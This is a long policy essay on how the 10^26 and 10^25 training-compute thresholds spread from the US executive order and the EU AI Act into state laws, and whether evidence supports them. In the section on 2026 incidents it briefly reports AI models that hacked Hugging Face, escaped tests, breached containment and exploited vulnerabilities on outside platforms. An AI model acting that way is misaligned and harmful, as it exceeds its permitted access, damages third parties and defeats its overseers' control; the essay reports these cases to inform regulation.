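None of the states could have learned from results, because there weren't any. Wiener introduced SB 1047 about three months after Biden's order, before any company had trained a model that crossed the threshold. Governor Hochul agreed to align New York's law with California's in December 2025, before California's law had taken effect. Illinois's legislature acted in May 2026, and California's first summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. The officials who copied Chile at least had a few years of investment returns to look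 at, though they misread them.

Legislators could learn about politics, however. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, other states learned that a governor who had vetoed a stricter bill would accept this one, and that the industry would tolerate it. Shipan and Volden point out that officials who only want to know how to get a policy adopted have all the information they need on the day it passes. This fits New York and Illinois well. It would also lead them to keep the original numbers, since a different number might upset a deal that had already worked.

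Neither New York nor Illinois copied California's 15-day reporting deadline, though they would have if they had just wanted to look like California. Imitation would explain the speed, but it wouldn't explain why they chose not to copy the deadline.

There is some evidence of competition between states. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that Newsom and Hochul were particularly sensitive to the risk that an overly strict law could stop their states from profiting from AI, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. This would help explain why New York cut its fines to amounts close to California's. But this is a lobbyist's account of his own success, so it needs some caution. It also doesn't explain why Illinois then added a duty that neither state had.

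Federal pressure does not directly explain the copying. President Trump's order of December 2025 threatened funding for states with AI laws he disliked, which gave states a reason to weaken or drop their laws but not to put 10^26 in them. It may have indirectly encouraged states to match each other's laws, because critics complained mostly about a "patchwork" of state laws, and that complaint is harder to make about three nearly identical ones.

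Anchoring is harder to test. The closest case is the EU, where negotiators started with a draft threshold of 10^26 and moved it by one power of ten. In California, Wiener kept 10^26 in 2025 even though the largest models had grown about tenfold. Anchoring would produce that, but so would a deliberate decision to reuse a number that had already made it through one round of bargaining. Psychologists can separate the two by giving people different starting numbers at random and comparing their answers, but nobody has done this with a legislature.

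There is better evidence that lawmakers copy a number because it is the one they know about, at least early on. In April 2024 one California committee mentioned only the federal threshold. By June another committee knew about the EU's as well, so ignorance of the alternative doesn't explain the later versions of the bill.

By 2025 legislators may also have started to take the number for granted. "Frontier model" had no agreed meaning when Wiener published his first outline in 2023. Two years later, two state legislatures had passed bills that used 10^26 to define it, and anyone proposing another figure would have seemed to be changing what the law was about.

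### Who carried the text between states?

OpenAI first wanted relief from state laws altogether. In March 2025, when 741 state AI bills were pending, it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would spare American companies from "overly burdensome state laws" (Fortune, 2025). In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI asked for rules that were "clear and consistent nationwide".

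When Congress didn't act, the company changed its approach. Lehane told Politico in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard", a plan he calls "reverse federalism". He said he modelled it on data privacy, where technology lobbyists obtained near-identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Many privacy advocates saw those laws as gifts to the industry, partly because they prevented people from suing.

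Politico reports that OpenAI's lobbyists gave substantial input before California and New York settled their rules. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that the company had weakened New York's law largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's. Calvin is hardly neutral, since he had clashed with OpenAI over several bills and the company had subpoenaed him. But Lehane also claimed particular success in shaping both laws through the governors, so the two opponents agree on the main fact. (Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions.)

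This lobbying can explain only some of New York's matching figures. The state's bill already had the 10^26 threshold in June 2025, months before amendments aligned it with California's law. Those amendments introduced the $500 million revenue floor, the casualty threshold of 50 and the $1 million fine.

In Illinois, Anthropic helped negotiate changes to the bill, along with the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, an advocacy group. Tech Jack Solutions' *Illinois Senate Passes SB 315* (2026), a summary of local reporting, reports that the resulting amendments postponed a deadline from 2027 to 2028, added transparency requirements, made large developers file statements and pay fees, and clarified that the bill created no civil liability. None of these changes concerns a figure that Illinois shares with the other two states. They show that Anthropic helped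 shape the bill, but not that it supplied the matching numbers.

Advocates probably also carry numbers from one state to another. Calvin worked on California's law and followed New York's closely, and Scott Wisor of Secure AI helped shape the Illinois bill, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. People in these positions read one another's bills and can tell a sponsor in a new state which clauses stayed in the final law elsewhere. None of these accounts identifies who put 10^26 or $500 million into the Illinois draft. It could have been an advocate, a lobbyist or a legislative lawyer working from California's law.

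Illinois's legislators also had their own reason to match the other two states' numbers. According to Dougherty, they estimated that the three states have about 20% of the country's population but roughly 40% of its AI market. If the three states agreed, they could set something close to a national rule without Congress.

### One number, or this number?

Companies might want matching laws because one set of rules is cheaper to follow, or because the rules being matched are lenient. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* gives the first reason, warning that companies could face 50 different safety standards. Gizmodo gives the second, describing OpenAI's campaign as an effort to make state regulation as favourable as possible.

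The cost argument is stronger for wording than for numbers. If two states define an incident differently or require different forms, a company has to do some of the work twice, and the requirements might conflict. Numbers of the same kind rarely conflict. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, and one that has estimated a model's training compute can compare it with both 10^25 and 10^26 in seconds, provided that both laws count the same computation. Complying with several numbers therefore costs a company little more than complying with only the strictest one. How much a company would gain from the single deadline or fine it asks for depends mainly on which one the states choose.

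New York's alignment with California supports the less flattering reading. New York cut its maximum fines by 90%. It also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). If OpenAI had cared only about uniformity, it could have asked California to adopt New York's stricter terms. But California had already enacted its law, so New York's unfinished one was much easier to change.

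MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes Illinois's definitions and enforcement as nearly identical to those of the other two states, but Illinois added annual independent audits. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for a copy of the other two laws, without audits, and was pleasantly surprised. The two companies' support is hard to explain if they wanted only uniform rules or only weak ones.

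The audits may not have been much of a burden for OpenAI. The NYU centre points out that they check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, not whether the framework is any good. Lehane also told Politico that relatively strong rules could help halt or reverse growing public opposition to AI, a benefit that would justify some burden.

Neither reading explains 10^26 well. OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained models above that threshold, so they would have duties under either 10^26 or 10^25. The lower threshold would cover more of their smaller models, but also more of their competitors, and Anthropic's own 2026 framework uses 10^25. Lehane (2026), *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, lists three essential elements that OpenAI says states should share: published safety frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits. The list doesn't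 include a compute threshold or any other figure.

The leading companies had much more at stake in the fines and duties, and focused their effort on those. The most likely reason 10^26 survived each round is that it was already in the text and nobody with influence minded it much.

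## Do the compute thresholds rest on evidence?

Nobody with influence objected to 10^26, but that is no reason to think it is a good number. There is a lot of evidence that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. This is easy to confuse with the claim that models start to become dangerous somewhere near 10^25 or 10^26 operations, which has hardly any evidence behind it. Only something like that second claim could justify choosing one number over another.

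### More computation, more capability

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its *loss* measures how badly it does this, so a lower loss is better. The 2020 paper on scaling laws, whose formula regulators now use to estimate training compute, also found that loss falls as a power of the compute, if developers choose the model's size well:

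L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a drop of about 11%. Some of the trends in the paper held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Heim and Koessler connect compute to danger in several steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, which isn't dangerous in itself, but models with a lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if somebody misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. People also rely on capable models more, so a failure does more harm. Each connection is weaker than the one before, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale risk.

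The loss curve has no step, either. A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%, whether it is from 10^22 to 10^23 operations or from 10^25 to 10^26. A regulator can use the curve to predict that a larger model will be better at predicting text, but not to choose a threshold. Some abilities may appear more suddenly than the loss falls, but the curve doesn't show how much compute they will require.

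Training compute is most useful for predicting which model is more capable when the models used very different amounts of it. A model trained with 10^26 operations will almost certainly be more capable than one trained with 10^20, but between 10^25 and 10^26, differences in data and training methods can easily matter more than the difference in compute.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter, so their case for thresholds doesn't depend on a precise relationship between compute and risk. A model above the threshold would get a closer look, and tests of what it can do would then determine which safeguards it needs. They accept some precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided that regulators can remove any that turn out to be unnecessary. They argue that compute works well as a filter because an outside party such as a cloud provider can check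 a developer's total without seeing trade secrets. Developers would also find it hard to evade a threshold, since using less compute generally produces a worse model. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold spares small companies.

For a filter like this to work, most of the dangerous models have to be above the threshold, and there has to be some way to catch the others. The threshold doesn't have to be exactly where the danger begins. A tax office can give large returns extra attention without believing that fraud starts at a particular income.

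### Has anyone measured where the danger begins?

Researchers could test a compute threshold by training a series of models with the same methods and similar data, using 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. They would give each model the same tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen, and see where the success rate climbed. The largest model alone would cost about $100 million at 2023 prices, and the researchers would have to repeat the experiment as training methods improved. None of the governments that adopted a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 cited an experiment like this.

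Safety testers mostly examine models that companies have built for other reasons. These models differ in data, methods and later training as well as compute, so if one turns out to be dangerous and another doesn't, compute may not be the reason.

Scott Wiener relied on tests like these in 2024 to defend the 10^26 threshold, arguing that it excluded models already found to have no hazardous capabilities. This is the closest any sponsor came to giving safety evidence for a threshold, and it is a fair reason not to regulate the tested models.

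It is a weaker reason to exempt everything else up to 10^26. The bill's threshold was about ten times the compute of the models Wiener was describing, and no one could test a model from the middle of that range until someone had built it. Wiener's expectation that the next generation probably wouldn't be hazardous was a forecast.

The test results also apply to particular models, not to an amount of computation. If a developer trains a new model with 10^25 operations and much better methods, we can learn very little about it from the tests of early 2024. So even if Wiener was right about the models of 2024, his evidence for the threshold has weakened since.

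In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued more broadly that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that the thresholds governments had chosen lacked scientific support. At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, an AI company, and had co-written the white paper that offered 10^26 as an example.

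Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper raised relevant challenges but lacked nuance about what compute thresholds are for, and misdescribed the rules that already used them. The US order and the EU act mostly use thresholds to make companies notify the government, test their models and report what they find. On this view, Hooker judged the thresholds as risk assessments when they were meant to be used as a filter.

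This is a good answer to the claim that compute is useless to regulators, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the numbers, and Heim and Koessler don't claim that it does. They write that there is "high uncertainty" about the risk from models trained with different amounts of compute, so a low threshold may cover too many models and a high one too few. Hooker and her critics therefore agree that nobody knows where the danger begins, but disagree about whether regulators can make good use of compute in the meantime.

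The incidents of 2026 could supply some of the missing evidence. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). By November the Governor of California was citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped tests and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. If the companies published the training compute of every model involved, the lowest total would set an upper limit on the compute at which this particular danger begins with current methods. That would be a single data point and wouldn't cover biological weapons, but legislators had less evidence than that when they chose 10^26.

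### How many models are above the thresholds?

Researchers have counted the models above each threshold much more carefully than they have measured the danger. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many foundation models would exceed each one by the end of 2028. For comparison, they also gave Epoch AI's count of publicly available models in April 2025:

| Threshold | Count in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
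|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They started with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% into training models for release in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. Most of it goes to the largest models, and in 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for about 90% of the training compute.

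The number of models that cross each fixed threshold in a year keeps rising. It would be much steadier if the threshold moved with the largest model. A law covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest so far would capture 14 to 16 new models a year throughout the period, according to the median forecast.

A regulator's workload could be smaller or larger than expected from these numbers. Some of the models are available only in China, and some may generate only images or video and so might not count as general-purpose under EU law. But Epoch's database includes only notable models, and a company that modifies somebody else's model can take on its own duties.

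Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that the EU's 10^25 threshold would cover more companies than intended. When the negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, Philipp Hacker knew of no more than about four models above it. Sixteen months later there were about 30. This supports Clark's prediction, though less than it seems to, because one company can release several of the models. (In 2026 Clark's own company recommended 10^25, so it evidently no longer saw the wider coverage as a fault.)

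The counts are useful for deciding how many staff an AI office needs. They don't show whether a threshold is in the right place, because a list of 165 models could contain a hundred dangerous ones or none. The counts also depend heavily on outsiders' estimates of training compute, and in December 2026 many of those estimates turned out to be too high.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 scaling-laws paper. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, gives the loss of the company's models over time. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

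Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, gave more detail the same day. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he said that some of the models below 10^26 FLOPs had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, that some had used considerably less compute than that, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the totals. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays his clarification that the figures include the training that comes after pretraining, so Anthropic didn't get below 10^26 by leaving that training out of the count.

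This is the strongest evidence so far against 10^26 as a filter. GPT-4, from March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations. If the compute of the leading models had continued to grow fourfold a year, then three years later they would have used about

2 × 10^25 × 4^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27

Some frontier models in 2026 used less than a twelfth of that, and less than five times as much compute as GPT-4. The White House had expected the next generation of leading models to cross 10^26 operations, but three years later some of the most advanced models still hadn't.

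Kaplan and McCandlish don't conclude that compute has stopped mattering, and McCandlish called it an important foundation of AI research. A company with more chips can run more experiments to find better algorithms, even if its final training run is modest. That makes a developer's total computing resources a better sign of what it can achieve than the size of any one training run, but the laws count only individual runs.

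"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. On the same forum page, another user guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations. If that guess is right, the threshold still covers the largest models but misses the tier just below them.

A company might want to make its totals look small so it can boast about efficient training. But the disclosure also weakens the case for a threshold Anthropic had supported and strengthens the case for a stricter one. McCandlish said a threshold of 10^25 might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do and more Claude models would be regulated. He considered this reasonable.

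### What the law covers

Under California's SB 53, a single model above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, but it doesn't bring all of the company's models under the law. The requirements for a published safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports apply to the company's frontier models, as does the requirement to assess risk from what the California Legislature's digest calls "internal use of its frontier models". The act only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

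Suppose company A has $2 billion in revenue and has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and three with 6 × 10^25. It is a large frontier developer, but its main duties concern only the first model. Company B has $5 billion in revenue and has trained four models with 9 × 10^25 operations each. It isn't a frontier developer, so it has none of these duties, even if one of its models is the most capable in the world. The EU would presume that all eight models pose systemic risk.

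Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 appear to fall outside the core of California's law, although the company is probably covered because of its larger models. New York and Illinois use the same threshold and much the same definition of a frontier model, so the same is probably true there. Anthropic can still voluntarily publish safety information about the models outside the law's core.

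The gap is a little narrower than this suggests, because California counts later training toward a model's total compute. If a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then upgrades it four times, using 10^25 each time, the last version has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model, even though no single round of training crossed the threshold.

In September 2025 the California State Assembly listed "excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold" among the changes that narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. At the time, this may have looked like a minor concession on less capable models.

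According to IT之家, McCandlish argued that SB 53's reliance on 10^26 operations alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the law. This is the least convincing part of his case, because the hack didn't cause the kind of harm that SB 53 requires before a loss of control is reportable. The law wouldn't have covered it even if the models had used 10^28 operations. OpenAI identified another gap when it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 wouldn't have solved either problem.

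Efficient models are less of a problem for the EU than for California, partly because the EU's threshold is lower and partly because the Commission can designate models below it. California has no second way to catch models that its threshold misses, so the EU's approach is closer to the filter that Heim and Koessler had in mind.

### Sixfold a year

Anthropic's disclosure fits a longer trend. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many tests on one scale and used it to estimate how quickly training algorithms improve. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. Over three years that comes to

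6^3 = 216

so a level of capability that once took 10^26 operations would take

10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23

That is a training run with 10 billion parameters and about 7.7 trillion tokens. At the 10^18 operations per dollar implied by the 2023 white paper, it would cost about $460,000 instead of $100 million, even without any fall in the price of computing.

The same rate gives a sense of how much the choice between the European and American thresholds matters. Algorithms gain a factor of ten in

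log(10) ÷ log(6) ≈ 1.3 years

or about 15 months. If 10^26 was the right threshold when Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, then by this reasoning 10^25 was the right one by early 2025. Heim and Koessler expected the link between a fixed threshold and a level of risk to weaken gradually rather than abruptly. Sixfold a year is gradual in the sense that it doesn't happen overnight, but it is fast compared with a legislature.

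It also shows how quickly Wiener's evidence went out of date. The committee hearing on SB 1047 was in April 2024, 32 months before Anthropic's disclosure. Over that time the same rate gives a factor of 6^(32/12) ≈ 119, so 10^25 operations in December 2026 could achieve what took about 1.2 × 10^27 in April 2024. Wiener thought it prudent then to test anything above 10^26, so by his own argument it would now be prudent to test many models below that threshold.

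However, the factor of 216 is a rough estimate, and it is very sensitive to the yearly rate:

| Yearly gain | Gain over three years | Compute that replaces 10^26 | Cost at 10^18 operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $3.7 million |
| 6 times | 216 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $460,000 |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 10^23 | $100,000 |

The total falls well below the EU's 10^25 threshold at any of these rates, even the slowest.

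A more serious problem is that the gains may not apply equally at every scale. Some improvements help most in very large training runs, so a developer who can afford only a small run may not get the full benefit. Dividing GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 training operations by 216 gives about 9 × 10^22, which is below the level at which the Commission even presumes that a model is general-purpose. A model that small might match GPT-4 on mathematics, but it would have trouble storing as many facts. "The same capability" here means roughly the same score on a set of benchmarks.

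Benchmarks also measure danger only indirectly. A small model might match an older model's average score without matching its ability to plan a cyberattack, or it might plan attacks better but do worse at everything else. Small models also owe some of their efficiency to training on text from larger models, which someone had to train first.

Finally, the calculation concerns an old level of capability, and the world may have adapted to it. Heim and Koessler say a threshold should depend partly on how well society can cope with attacks. If companies have fixed the software flaws that a 2023-style model could find, a cheap copy of that model is less dangerous than the original would have been. But this doesn't help with the newest models. The rate also may not stay at six. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't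 grow much.

### What training totals leave out

A developer can also improve a model a lot after pretraining without adding much to its total compute. Heim and Koessler cite research that found such improvements can help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute as the main training run, and about 14% in the highest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. They used these low percentages to argue that regulators needn't count fine-tuning. But the low percentages also mean that a model can gain as much as it would from raising its training compute from the European threshold to the American one, while its official total hardly changes.

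Scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its training compute, offer little evidence for the thresholds. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Those skills also matter for some of the worst misuse.

Another way to get more from a model is to let it work longer on each question. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so for a model with 500 billion parameters

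1,000 tokens take 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^3 = 10^15 operations

100,000 tokens take 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^5 = 10^17 operations

An answer that takes a hundred times as much computation as a shorter one may be much better, but none of that computation counts as training. A user with a large budget can therefore get better answers from a model than its developer saw in testing, without any change in the training-compute threshold that applies to the model.

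Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster later that year. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that these methods matter but doesn't prove that they caused the acceleration. A regulator who watched only the size of pretraining runs could have missed the change in pace.

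Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, shows how much depends on what a law counts. Suppose the same 500-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens, and its developer uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters:

Training the small model: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 operations

Writing the tokens: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 operations

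The EU counts the computation for generating training data, so the small model's total is about 1.2 × 10^25 and the presumption of systemic risk applies. California's definition lists the original training run and later changes to the model but doesn't mention generated data. If generated data is therefore excluded, the total is 1.8 × 10^24, less than a fiftieth of the state's threshold. The two laws would classify this model differently even if California had copied the EU's threshold.

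## What happens to a copied number when its source or the technology changes?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, about four months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Neither of the two American texts that had done most to spread the 10^26 threshold was then in force, but California, New York, Illinois and South Korea adopted the figure afterwards. So did Connecticut, whose SB 5 protects whistleblowers at AI companies and uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

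No adopter is on record as having used the revocation to ask whether the number was still right. Five months later, New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act with 10^26 in it. In 2024, a California committee had traced SB 1047's threshold to the executive order, but when another committee analysed SB 53 in July 2025, it compared the threshold with SB 1047's instead. By November, South Korean officials could cite California's use of the number.

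Trump revoked the whole order, along with dozens of Biden's other orders, and made no finding that 10^26 was too high or too low. A legislator who had thought the figure sensible in 2024 therefore had no new reason to doubt it. But the figure had lost one practical advantage, because states no longer had a federal rule to match.

The order's figure of 10^26 was a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce set a definition, which the Secretary then had to keep up to date. The states copied the interim figure but not the requirement that an official replace it.

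### Who can change the threshold?

The European Commission has one of the strongest powers to change a compute threshold. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if they extend the period, but they can't rewrite the act.

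The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to change the threshold, but these can support opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more developers cross a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading developers. The article doesn't specify which reason should take priority.

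After its yearly reviews, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider other governments' thresholds, whether developers can tell early and easily that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check this. Training compute does well on all of these, so the review seems more likely to lead to a different number than a different measure.

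South Korea's government can change the threshold in its decree without a vote in parliament. The first decree went from a published draft to binding rules in about ten weeks.

New York and Illinois wrote 10^26 into their statutes, so changing the number would ordinarily require passing another statute. That doesn't have to be slow, as New York's 2026 amendments showed.

| Jurisdiction | Who can change the compute threshold | How long it might take | Result so far |
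|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Three to six months after the Commission adopts a delegated act | Still 10^25 |
| California | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | About a year after a recommendation | First review due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York | The legislature | Under three months for the 2026 amendments | Kept 10^26 when it rewrote the law |
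| Illinois | The legislature | One legislative session | Most of the law applies only from January 2027 |
| South Korea | The government, by decree | About ten weeks for the first decree | No known change |

Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, had warned Newsom's working group in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that California might neglect this subject. They called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, but predicted that legislators would probably leave it out "without key champions".

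They listed three obstacles: companies worry about sudden changes, legislators worry that an agency will stretch the law beyond what they intended, and the agency may not have the expertise to choose a good number. They suggested predictable reviews, a clause that limits the agency's power by stating the law's purpose, and a competent agency with enough staff and data. A purpose clause could, for example, let the agency add only models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a named risk.

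Weil and colleagues cited SB 1047 as a bill that had lost its updating mechanism, apart from an adjustment for inflation. This seems too harsh, because the version Newsom vetoed still required a state agency to update the compute threshold starting in 2027. SB 53 is a better example of what they feared. It has the predictable reviews they wanted, but it only lets a department suggest a new number, while the vetoed bill would have let an agency change it.

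### Should an update raise or lower the number?

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published an outside study of how to update the EU's threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising it from 10^25 to 10^26. (The study does not represent the Commission's position. One of its authors is Lennart Heim, who had also co-written the 2024 defence of compute as a first filter.)

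They thought the threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that regulators could examine each one properly. At 10^25 it would also cover many models from the previous generation that probably posed no systemic risk. They were very unsure how many, and their forecasts for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007. That range is too wide to be much help to an office deciding how many people to hire.

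Gains in algorithms favour a lower threshold, but Erben and colleagues also give two reasons to raise it. Society may adapt to an ability that was once dangerous, for example by using AI to defend against it, and regulators can examine only a limited number of models.

The right direction depends on what the regulator wants to keep constant. Suppose the Commission updates 10^25 three years after the negotiators chose it, and wants to cover the same level of ability as before. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the new threshold should be

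10^25 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22

If the Commission instead wants the threshold to keep pace with the largest models, and their training compute grows fourfold a year, it should be

10^25 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^26

The second figure is about 14,000 times the first. Neither is very attractive, because the lower one is below even the 10^23 at which the Commission presumes a model is general-purpose, and the higher one would exclude many of the most capable models of 2026. But the calculation shows why "update the number" gives officials little guidance, since two of them could agree on every trend and still want to move the threshold in opposite directions.

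Erben and colleagues chose to have the threshold follow the leading models. They wanted regulators to lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models. They wanted regulators to use other means to deal with models that reproduced dangerous abilities more cheaply. They based this partly on the observation that training compute was growing faster than algorithms were improving, but stressed that the measurements were very uncertain.

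That observation now looks doubtful. Erben and colleagues estimated that compute was growing four to five times a year, which is less than the later sixfold estimate for algorithms. They had also warned that their approach could fail if algorithms improved faster than compute grew. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that something like this has happened. They acknowledged that their advice might date quickly, and wrote that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

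Their work on *how* to adjust a threshold has held up better. One option is a formula, such as a threshold ten times lower than the largest known training run. If the largest known run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If a company then announced a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and the law would no longer cover a model trained with 10^26, even though that model hadn't changed. A leading company could therefore help exempt its own smaller models by publicising a very large one. The formula would also depend on estimates that may be wrong, as many outside estimates of Claude's training compute evidently were.

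Regulators could instead review the number at fixed intervals. This gives them time to consult, but companies can plan their training runs around the dates, and a lot can change between reviews. With compute growing fourfold a year, even a six-month interval means allowing for

4^(6/12) = 2

or a doubling before the next review. The remaining option is a permanent expert body that follows developments continuously. It could react fastest, but would need the most staff, and companies would have less warning. Erben and colleagues leaned towards a permanent body, and also suggested reviews twice a year with published guidance on where the threshold was likely to go.

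### The EU's argument over 10^25

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision together with a way for companies to rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk. The act already lets companies contest that presumption. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider reform of digital law.

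In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update by 9 April, although experts and governments had urged one and observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

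The EU has since amended the AI Act without changing the number. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, makes many changes but amends none of the articles between Article 50 and Article 56. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office gained its power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August and sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Enforcement therefore began with the threshold of December 2023 still in place.

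The Commission now has better advice if it wants to revise the figure. In June 2026 it appointed a scientific panel of independent experts, whose listed fields of expertise include compute measurement. But the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* gives the panel's first areas of work, discussed on 23 November, as evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Revising the threshold isn't among them. By early December there was no sign of a delegated act.

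The panel had also contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, including one asking for a list of every case in which a model had breached containment. If the office also asked how much compute had gone into each of those models, it would have some of the evidence on danger that the negotiators lacked in 2023.

The Commission's inaction has turned out fairly well so far. In 2025 most of the pressure was to raise the threshold, and raising it to 10^26 would have removed the presumption from most of Anthropic's 2026 models. I doubt officials foresaw this. Outside experts advised the EU to adopt the American number in 2025, but in 2026 Anthropic, an American company, recommended the European one.

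### When a copy takes effect before the original

The EU changed its timetable for high-risk AI after other countries had borrowed the category. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. On 7 May negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Bracy in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. The change came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

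One reason was that the technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to meet the law's requirements, were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

South Korea's duties for high-impact AI, which resemble the EU's duties for high-risk AI, came into force in January 2026, nearly two years before the first of the EU's will apply, though the ministry promised at least a year without fines. A country that copied the EU's categories and hoped to rely on its standards and enforcement experience too now has to write its own standards or wait for the EU's.

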